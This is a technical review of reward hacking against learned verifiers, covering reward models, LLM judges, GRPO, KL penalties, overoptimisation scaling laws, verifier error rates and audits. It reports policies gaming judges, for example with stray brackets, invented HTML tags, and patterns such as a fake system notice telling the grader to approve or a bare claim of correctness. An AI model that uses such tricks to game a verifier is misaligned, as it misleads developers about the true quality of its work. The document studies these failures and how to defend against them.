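# Reward hacking of learned verifiers: how proxy quality scores are gamed and what makes them robust

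## What a learned verifier is and how a model is trained against one

A learned verifier is a trained model that scores the output of another model. Developers use one when they want a language model to write better answers, essays or programs and nobody has time to read every attempt. The model that produces the output is called the policy. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality the developers want. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

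For example, a call centre manager wants callers' problems solved but cannot listen to every call, so she pays staff a bonus for short ones. Calls that solve the problem do tend to be shorter than calls that make no progress, but some staff find that they can also shorten a call by transferring the caller or hanging up. The average call length falls, but those callers ring back because their problems weren't solved.

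Developers of language models are in much the same position as the manager. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that properties such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Training can also produce a very large number of answers to mark. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass through the questions would produce about nine million answers.

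The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops measuring well when people start aiming at it. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that games a score gets better at earning that score on new examples too, but the score differs from the quality it is meant to measure.

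### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is a rule-based checker, an ordinary program that involves no learning. It extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key, or runs submitted code against a set of tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rule-based checkers are consistent and need little compute, but they are also literal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a string-matching program that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. It also cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

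A reward model learns from human comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a language model with a single number as its output trains on the pairs. The usual training loss is

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the score of the chosen response climbs above that of the rejected one. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

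An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates an output, usually a general-purpose model following written instructions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They described three formats, in which the judge scores one answer, chooses between two, or grades an answer with the help of a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same three formats and recommends providing a reference solution for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

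Developers often match the verifier to the task. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for one family of questions, a program that tests mathematical equivalence for another, and test cases for code. For five other question sets, a small language model is given the question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and outputs YES or NO.

Many tasks have no single correct answer to match. A rubric judge deals with these by marking a list of weighted criteria as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt in medicine and science, and computed the reward as

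reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. A response that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one earns 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. A rule-based check is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion. Some systems use both. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) weights a judge's rubric score and a rule-based check 9 to 1, with the check meant to limit gaming.

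Each of these verifiers normally scores a finished response. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning, typically labelling it correct, neutral or incorrect. This gives the policy more detailed feedback, and a lucky guess after bad reasoning no longer earns full credit. However, *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this replaces a check on the final answer with a learned model, which can be biased or gamed, unlike a trustworthy answer check.

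### Two ways of optimising against a score

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N outputs for one prompt, the verifier scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. If the developers then fine-tune the policy on the outputs they kept, the method becomes rejection sampling. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used best-of-500 selection to compare reward models, and those trained on step-by-step labels picked correct solutions more often than those trained on outcomes.

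Best-of-N selects outputs that the verifier overrates more often as N grows, even if neither the policy nor the verifier changes. Suppose one output in a hundred has a feature that the verifier overrates so much that it scores these outputs above all others. With N = 4, best-of-N selects such an output about 4% of the time. With N = 500, it does so more than 99% of the time.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One step runs as follows.

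1. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each output a reward r.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each output: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The update makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those of outputs with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a single step can push.

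If the verifier accepts three outputs in a group of eight (r = 1) and rejects five (r = 0), the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each accepted output then has an advantage of about +1.29, and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three acceptances was a mistake, the bad output gets the same advantage as the two good ones, because the formula uses the verifier's scores and not the true reward.

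Dividing by the standard deviation gives rarely accepted outputs a large advantage, which can encourage gaming. If the verifier accepts just one output in a group of 64, that output's advantage is about 7.9. This is useful when the output is a rare correct solution to a hard problem, but harmful when the verifier accepted it by mistake. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, which reduces the advantage in this example to about 0.98. When all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does.

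Developers usually want to know, and to limit, how far training has moved the policy from the model it started as. The standard measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum over outputs x of P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P is the policy's probability for an output and Q is the starting model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows large when the policy often produces outputs that the starting model almost never would. If the starting model answers "yes" half the time and the trained policy does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 in natural-log units. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though it is often called one. GRPO subtracts a multiple of the divergence from its objective, and *DeepSeekMath* used a multiplier of 0.04. A larger multiplier keeps the policy closer to its starting point,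 which tends to reduce gaming but slows learning. Researchers plot quality against this distance to see where quality stops improving as the score rises.

### False positives and false negatives

A verifier that accepts or rejects outputs can err by accepting a bad one (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs it rejects.

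Gupta and Joshi report both rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The language-model verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. The rule-based checker had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 10.4%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical answers, half of them correct.

| Verdict | 500 right answers | 500 wrong answers |
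|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier accepts | 419 | 168 (false positives) |
| Language-model verifier rejects | 81 (false negatives) | 332 |
| Rule-based checker accepts | 448 | 0 |
| Rule-based checker rejects | 52 (false negatives) | 500 |

The share of reward that goes to wrong answers depends on how many answers are wrong as well as on the verifier's error rates. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are right, as may happen early in training on hard problems, the same language-model verifier accepts about 302 wrong answers and 84 right ones, so most of the reward goes to wrong answers. Some learned verifiers lean towards rejecting answers instead. The survey also cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

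Error rates don't show whether a verifier's errors follow a pattern, which matters for training. If the errors fall at random among the right answers and among the wrong ones, the average gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is multiplied by 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). This factor is about 0.5 for the language-model verifier in the table. The reward still favors right answers on average, and Gupta and Joshi find that such errors mostly slow learning. Errors that depend on a property of the response, such as an opening phrase, are more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce that property. An exploitable false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts because of a property the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

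### The four parts of a scoring system

The judge is one of four parts of the scoring system, and each part can fail while the others work. Suppose a policy is learning to write essays and a language model grades them.

The metric is the property that the score should measure and the rule for adding up its parts. If the metric gives one point for every claim with a sound citation, an essay of forty well-sourced but unconnected facts scores higher than a good argument with ten sound citations. The grader has applied the rule correctly, and a perfect human marker would give the same grade.

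The judge model is the language model that reads the essay. The metric may rightly depend on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but the model may be too weak to tell. It then gives credit to essays that merely have "therefore" in the expected places.

The prompt is the set of instructions to the judge. A capable model with a sound metric will still pass invented sources if the prompt tells it to assume that unfamiliar references are real.

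The interface covers what the judge sees, the form of its verdict, and what parts of the scoring process the policy can see or alter. If the system saves money by showing the judge only the first 1,000 words of each essay, the policy can fill the rest with nonsense without lowering its score. Improving the other three parts won't fix this, because the judge still won't see the rest of the essay.

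The parts sometimes overlap. A rubric is in the prompt but defines the metric, and a judge that totals its own scores computes part of the metric. Still, changing one part can have a large effect. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two answers to compare in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to reason step by step, a prompt change, reduced this to 6, and supplying a reference solution, mainly an interface change, reduced it to 3. The sample is tiny and the model is from 2023, but the judge and the metric stayed the same throughout.

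Changing the metric also changes the policy trained against it. Gunjal and colleagues kept gpt-4o-mini as the judge but replaced its plain 1-to-10 score with one guided by a rubric for each prompt. The resulting policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Because gpt-4o-mini also graded that test, part of the gain could reflect the judge's biases. The gain was up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where such biases have much less room to affect the score.

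Developers would benefit from knowing which of the four parts makes a scoring system hard to game, since rewriting a prompt takes an afternoon, a stronger judge adds to the cost of every training step, and a better metric may need experts to write it. Static accuracy, meaning accuracy on a fixed set of outputs that nobody has optimised against the verifier, is not enough to identify that part. GPT-4's three remaining errors in twenty could be harmless accidents, or they could share a trigger that a policy in training would find and repeat.

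## Why scores rise while quality falls under optimisation

Best-of-N sampling favours flawed outputs that the verifier overrates. If one output in a hundred is like this, the chance that N samples include at least one is 1 − 0.99^N.

Sampling more outputs (a larger N) also improves the best ordinary output, so quality rises before it falls. Suppose the true quality of ordinary outputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the verifier ranks them perfectly. The 1% of outputs that are flawed have a true quality of 0, but the verifier ranks them above all the others. The expected quality of the selected output is then the expected quality of the best of N ordinary outputs multiplied by 0.99^N, the probability that none of the N sampled outputs is flawed.

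| N | Chance of selecting a flawed output | Expected best of N ordinary outputs | Expected quality of the selected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.83 | 0.22 |

The proxy reward increases with each row of the table. Someone who saw only that score would choose N = 256 and get outputs little better than a random draw.

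### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy leaves no room for gaming at all. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

where each term is the policy's average reward. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes the outputs worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

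Their main theorem concerns policies that can assign any probability to each action, as a language model can to its outputs. If the true reward distinguishes between policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, which gives the policy nothing to learn from, or if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The result is so restrictive because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, and the weights depend on the policy. Suppose a question has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy gives them 1, 0.6 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly but scores the middle one slightly too high. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst answer 45% of the time earns 0.55 on both measures. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns a higher proxy reward, 0.6, but a lower true reward, 0.5.

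Ignoring policies that have a low proxy reward or act very randomly doesn't help, because action probabilities can still vary freely among the remaining policies. The theorem does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though this leaves out the kitchen, but rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe because cleaning just that room then scores higher than cleaning the other two.

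The theorem shows that a harmful move exists, but not that training will make it. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a formal definition should capture realistic cases, and offers a different one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as follows. Hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training, but the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Optimising the three-answer proxy is not hacking under this definition, because the policy that maximises it always gives the best answer.

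### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far optimisation can go before quality drops. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

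They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α describes how R rises at first, and β describes the effect that eventually makes it fall. Both coefficients depend on the proxy.

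For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to an N of about 150. At N = 60,000, about 400 times as many samples, d is about 3.16 and the gain has fallen by about a third, to 0.66.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and seeing which fit the data, rather than by deriving them. However, they proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope approaches infinity there.

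Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across methods.

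Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances, this is half a point. The proxy promises too much, but quality still improves. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

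The experiment used only one set of prompts and one family of models. The gold model was itself a reward model, so the curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, also rose and then fell with methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect, and tries to separate the effect of the data budget from that of the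 divergence budget.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty should prevent the worst of this decline by penalising large departures from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail, depending on how often the proxy makes extreme errors.

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A policy can exploit a heavy tail by very rarely producing outputs with enormous errors, which barely changes its distribution of outputs.

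Suppose a policy shifts probability 10/t onto outputs whose error exceeds t. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more for any t, but the resulting KL divergence depends on the tail of the error distribution.

| Error threshold t | New probability of such outputs | KL cost if P(error > t) = 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL cost if P(error > t) = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | about 10 |
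| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | about 10 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence from the starting model needed for a given gain in proxy reward goes to zero as the errors become rarer and larger. A policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with a true reward no better than the starting model's. With the light tail, the same gain always requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit.

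They then tested two open reward models, scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 units of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

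These reward models therefore don't seem to have the flaw that the theorem requires. The proof also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to move away from the starting model than to settle on one of them. Their reassuring theorem assumes that errors and quality are independent, which is probably not true in practice. A bounded reward rules out this particular failure, because no single output can earn an enormous score.

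### Verifiers that accept or reject

A verifier that gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection is bounded in this way. Its errors can still weaken or reverse training. A good output earns 1 with probability 1 − FNR and a bad one with probability FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The gap between their average rewards is therefore the factor given earlier:

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

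Statisticians call this number Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad outputs more often than good ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the gap between good and bad outputs unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ, so the gap in average advantage is J/σ.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to derive how p, the probability of a bad output, changes during training:

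rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. Bad outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts.

The language-model verifier tested on MATH-500 has a J of about 0.50. If half the policy's answers are right, the verifier accepts 58.7% of all answers, and σ is about 0.49. Right answers then get an average advantage of +0.51 and wrong ones −0.51, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect verifier. The policy still moves in the right direction, but about half as fast.

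In this model, random verifier errors can make the policy learn much more slowly, but they don't change where it ends up. With a perfect verifier, the probability of a bad output eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the training time halves that probability instead of quartering it. A policy that never produces a right answer to a question can't learn one from any verifier, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

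Experiments largely support this. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With clean rewards, it scored 20.8.

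Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached without noise. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when only 30% were flipped, with J at 0.4. In another study, which combined a fixed training budget with a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The sign of J is therefore a useful guide to the direction of training, but some models fail well before J reaches zero.

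Some naturally occurring errors are also fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accept some wrong programs but still have a positive J. As the theory predicts, the share of false positives did not grow during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false positives inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20.

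### Why the verifier's reward cannot expose its own errors

The J calculation assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is correct. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a verifier that always accepts certain wrong outputs, which the policy can learn to produce more often. They assumed the verifier also accepts every correct output, so outputs fall into three groups: correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected.

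Correct outputs and accepted errors both earn a reward of 1, so training pushes the policy to produce more of either. Suppose the verifier rejects no correct outputs and accepts 60% of all outputs, and 30% of the accepted outputs are errors. Correct outputs then make up 42% of the total. If acceptance rises to 80% and the error share rises to 50%, the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the share of correct outputs falls to 40%.

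Two effects determine whether errors become a larger share of accepted outputs. First, the more accepted errors the policy already produces, the more they contribute to each update. Second, an update that favours correct outputs over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, for example if they share a format with correct outputs but are easier to write. This second effect can also reduce the error share. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when errors started at 10% of accepted outputs, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%.

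Moya and colleagues then proved that the problem can't be detected from the verifier's reward. Two training runs could have the same verifier, policy and random seed, but differ in whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both runs, so the updates, gradients and output probabilities are identical too. An alarm based on these values would have to go off in both runs or in neither.

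We can know that some accepted outputs are wrong without knowing which ones. The same records would also fit if the correct and incorrect outputs were swapped, and an update that removes errors in one case would remove correct outputs in the other. No update based on these records can therefore be guaranteed to reduce errors without losing correct outputs.

The proof covers every assignment of right and wrong that is consistent with the verifier's verdicts, including some that no developer would believe. A person who reads the outputs and recognises nonsense is using information that the training record does not contain. An audit supplies such information more systematically, by checking whether accepted outputs are correct.

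Moya and colleagues use audits to find errors, then train the model to make those errors less likely. A naive correction can also make correct outputs less likely, because the same model weights produce both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast total acceptance grows. If acceptance keeps growing at the same rate, any probability that errors lose must go to correct outputs.

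In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. At the start, roughly 30% of the model's outputs were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% were rejected. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted output, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a quarter of them, 95.2% were.

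At the start of this experiment, the verifier accepted about 43% of wrong outputs and rejected no correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.57. That is higher than the MATH-500 verifier's J, and the policy should have learned the task if the errors had been random. But the policy could easily repeat the errors by copying the hint.

Partial auditing probably succeeded partly because of that same simplicity. All the accepted errors came from one shortcut, so learning to avoid the audited errors helped to avoid the others. The audits were also always right. A task with many unrelated loopholes, or with auditors who make mistakes, would be a harder test.

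### Limits on the optimiser

Audits cost money, so developers often leave the verifier unchanged and limit the optimisation instead. The simplest way is to stop training early. This works if someone measures true quality often enough to notice when it peaks, because the proxy reward keeps rising after that point.

A KL penalty may have little more effect than stopping optimisation early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but varying it left the gold score at a given divergence from that model about the same. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

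In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried to steer the policy towards regions where the proxy is accurate, without tying it to the starting model. They argue that gaming often leads to a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a slight change to the output makes the score drop steeply. If true quality varies smoothly, two nearly identical outputs should have similar scores, so a large gap means the proxy has misjudged at least one of them.

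Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a penalty from the objective:

average proxy reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm applies the penalty by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again and using the difference. In one set of runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the outputs.

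They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, including its reasoning, and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives each policy's accuracy on test problems, with rule-based rewards for comparison.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rules | 1.5B policy, rules |
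|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a limit, the smaller policy (0.5B) learned to add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. Its judge score climbed steeply while its accuracy peaked early. The larger policy (1.5B) ended up far worse than before training. A KL penalty prevented that collapse, but it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about eight points when the rewards came from rules. Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy in every comparison. Even with it, policies trained with the judge stayed about 8 to 15 points behind those trained with rules, so it did not fully make up for the weaker verifier. The 0.5B figures are averages of three runs,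 while the 1.5B figures come from single runs.

A related method keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model to the current policy. On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with these resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model. Weakening the penalty did not produce the same gain. This suggests that quality depends on how a policy moves away from the starting model as well as how far, whereas Gao and colleagues saw a pattern in which divergence alone determined quality. However, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained nothing from the resets.

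Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient grew as gaming began, which could serve as a warning. However, the proof by Moya and colleagues means that no signal drawn from the training record alone can be reliable for every verifier. The gradient warning works only where false acceptances form sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could also have broad, flat regions of undeserved reward, and that their method might then encourage gaming, though they did not observe this. A judge that accepts almost any answer with a particular opening phrase might have such a region, since the rest of the answer could vary freely without lowering the score.

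## Which flaws in a verifier a policy finds first

A flaw in a verifier affects training only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered the checker to also accept any response containing the word "python". One model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. Another, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word during training, so it learned about as well as it did with a perfect checker.

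The verifier must also reward the output. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combine the two conditions in a single number, which they call exposure:

exposure = N × propensity × false positive rate

N is the number of responses in a training step. Propensity is the share of responses that show a flawed pattern, and the false positive rate here is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of responses per step that earn a reward through that pattern.

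Suppose a policy produces 256 responses in a training step. One pattern appears in 3% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, for an exposure of 256 × 0.03 × 0.6, or about 4.6 accepted responses. Another appears in 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 2.3. Training rewards the first pattern about twice as often, even though someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

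### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which pattern a policy exploits first. They took 14 patterns from earlier work on fooling LLM judges, none containing any real mathematics. Examples are a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", random characters, a fake system notice telling the grader to approve, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They submitted each pattern to seven judges as the answer to 471 mathematics problems and counted how often each judge accepted it.

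The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three starting policies this way and rotated the patterns' shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This kept a pattern's frequency independent of how often the judges accepted it.

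They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with a judge as the only source of reward. An exact checker separately recorded whether the answers were right. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of responses that showed it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only 2, and in 5 it had neither.

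Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Each winning pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation. The formula fitted to these runs puts the start at about step 58 for an exposure of 4.6 and about step 119 for an exposure of 2.3. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Lyu and colleagues set this threshold using four of the judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs with the other three.

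The false positive rate is still informative by itself. If we pick one exploited and one unexploited pattern at random from the runs with the four main judges, ranking them by false positive rate puts the exploited one higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure and 84.7% for propensity. Ranking them by the judge's static accuracy does so only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. The least accurate of these judges was exploited in one of its three runs on hard problems, while a more accurate verifier fine-tuned from it was exploited in all three.

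The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, far more than a developer would let through by accident. Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would disagree with either propensity or the false positive rate. The table shows two of these tests, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge.

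| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| A | Unsupported promise of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Unsupported promise of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Exploitation began earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the estimated step, but always within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

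### When an exploit is blocked or overtaken

Blocking the pattern that most often fools the judge in a test may not change what the policy exploits. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with one pattern always rejected. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs.

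Exposure predicted the winner in three of these four runs, and the false positive rate in none. In the run where exposure was wrong, it favoured the fake system notice. The judge accepted this notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs. GRPO rewards an output only for doing better than its group, so the notice gained very little. If the judge accepts a share q of all outputs, a pattern's average advantage is roughly

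(false positive rate − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

This is 0.09 for the system notice and 0.80 for the claim of authority, which the judge accepted 61% of the time and which won the run.

The same comparison explains why a second exploit sometimes replaces the first. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the false positive rate was 69% for "{" and 86% for "Thought process:". The policy initially wrote "{" about four times as often, so "{" spread first. But when nearly all the outputs in a group are "{", the average acceptance rate is close to 69%, so "{" is no longer accepted more often than average. "Thought process:" still is, and it had replaced "{" by step 300 in both runs.

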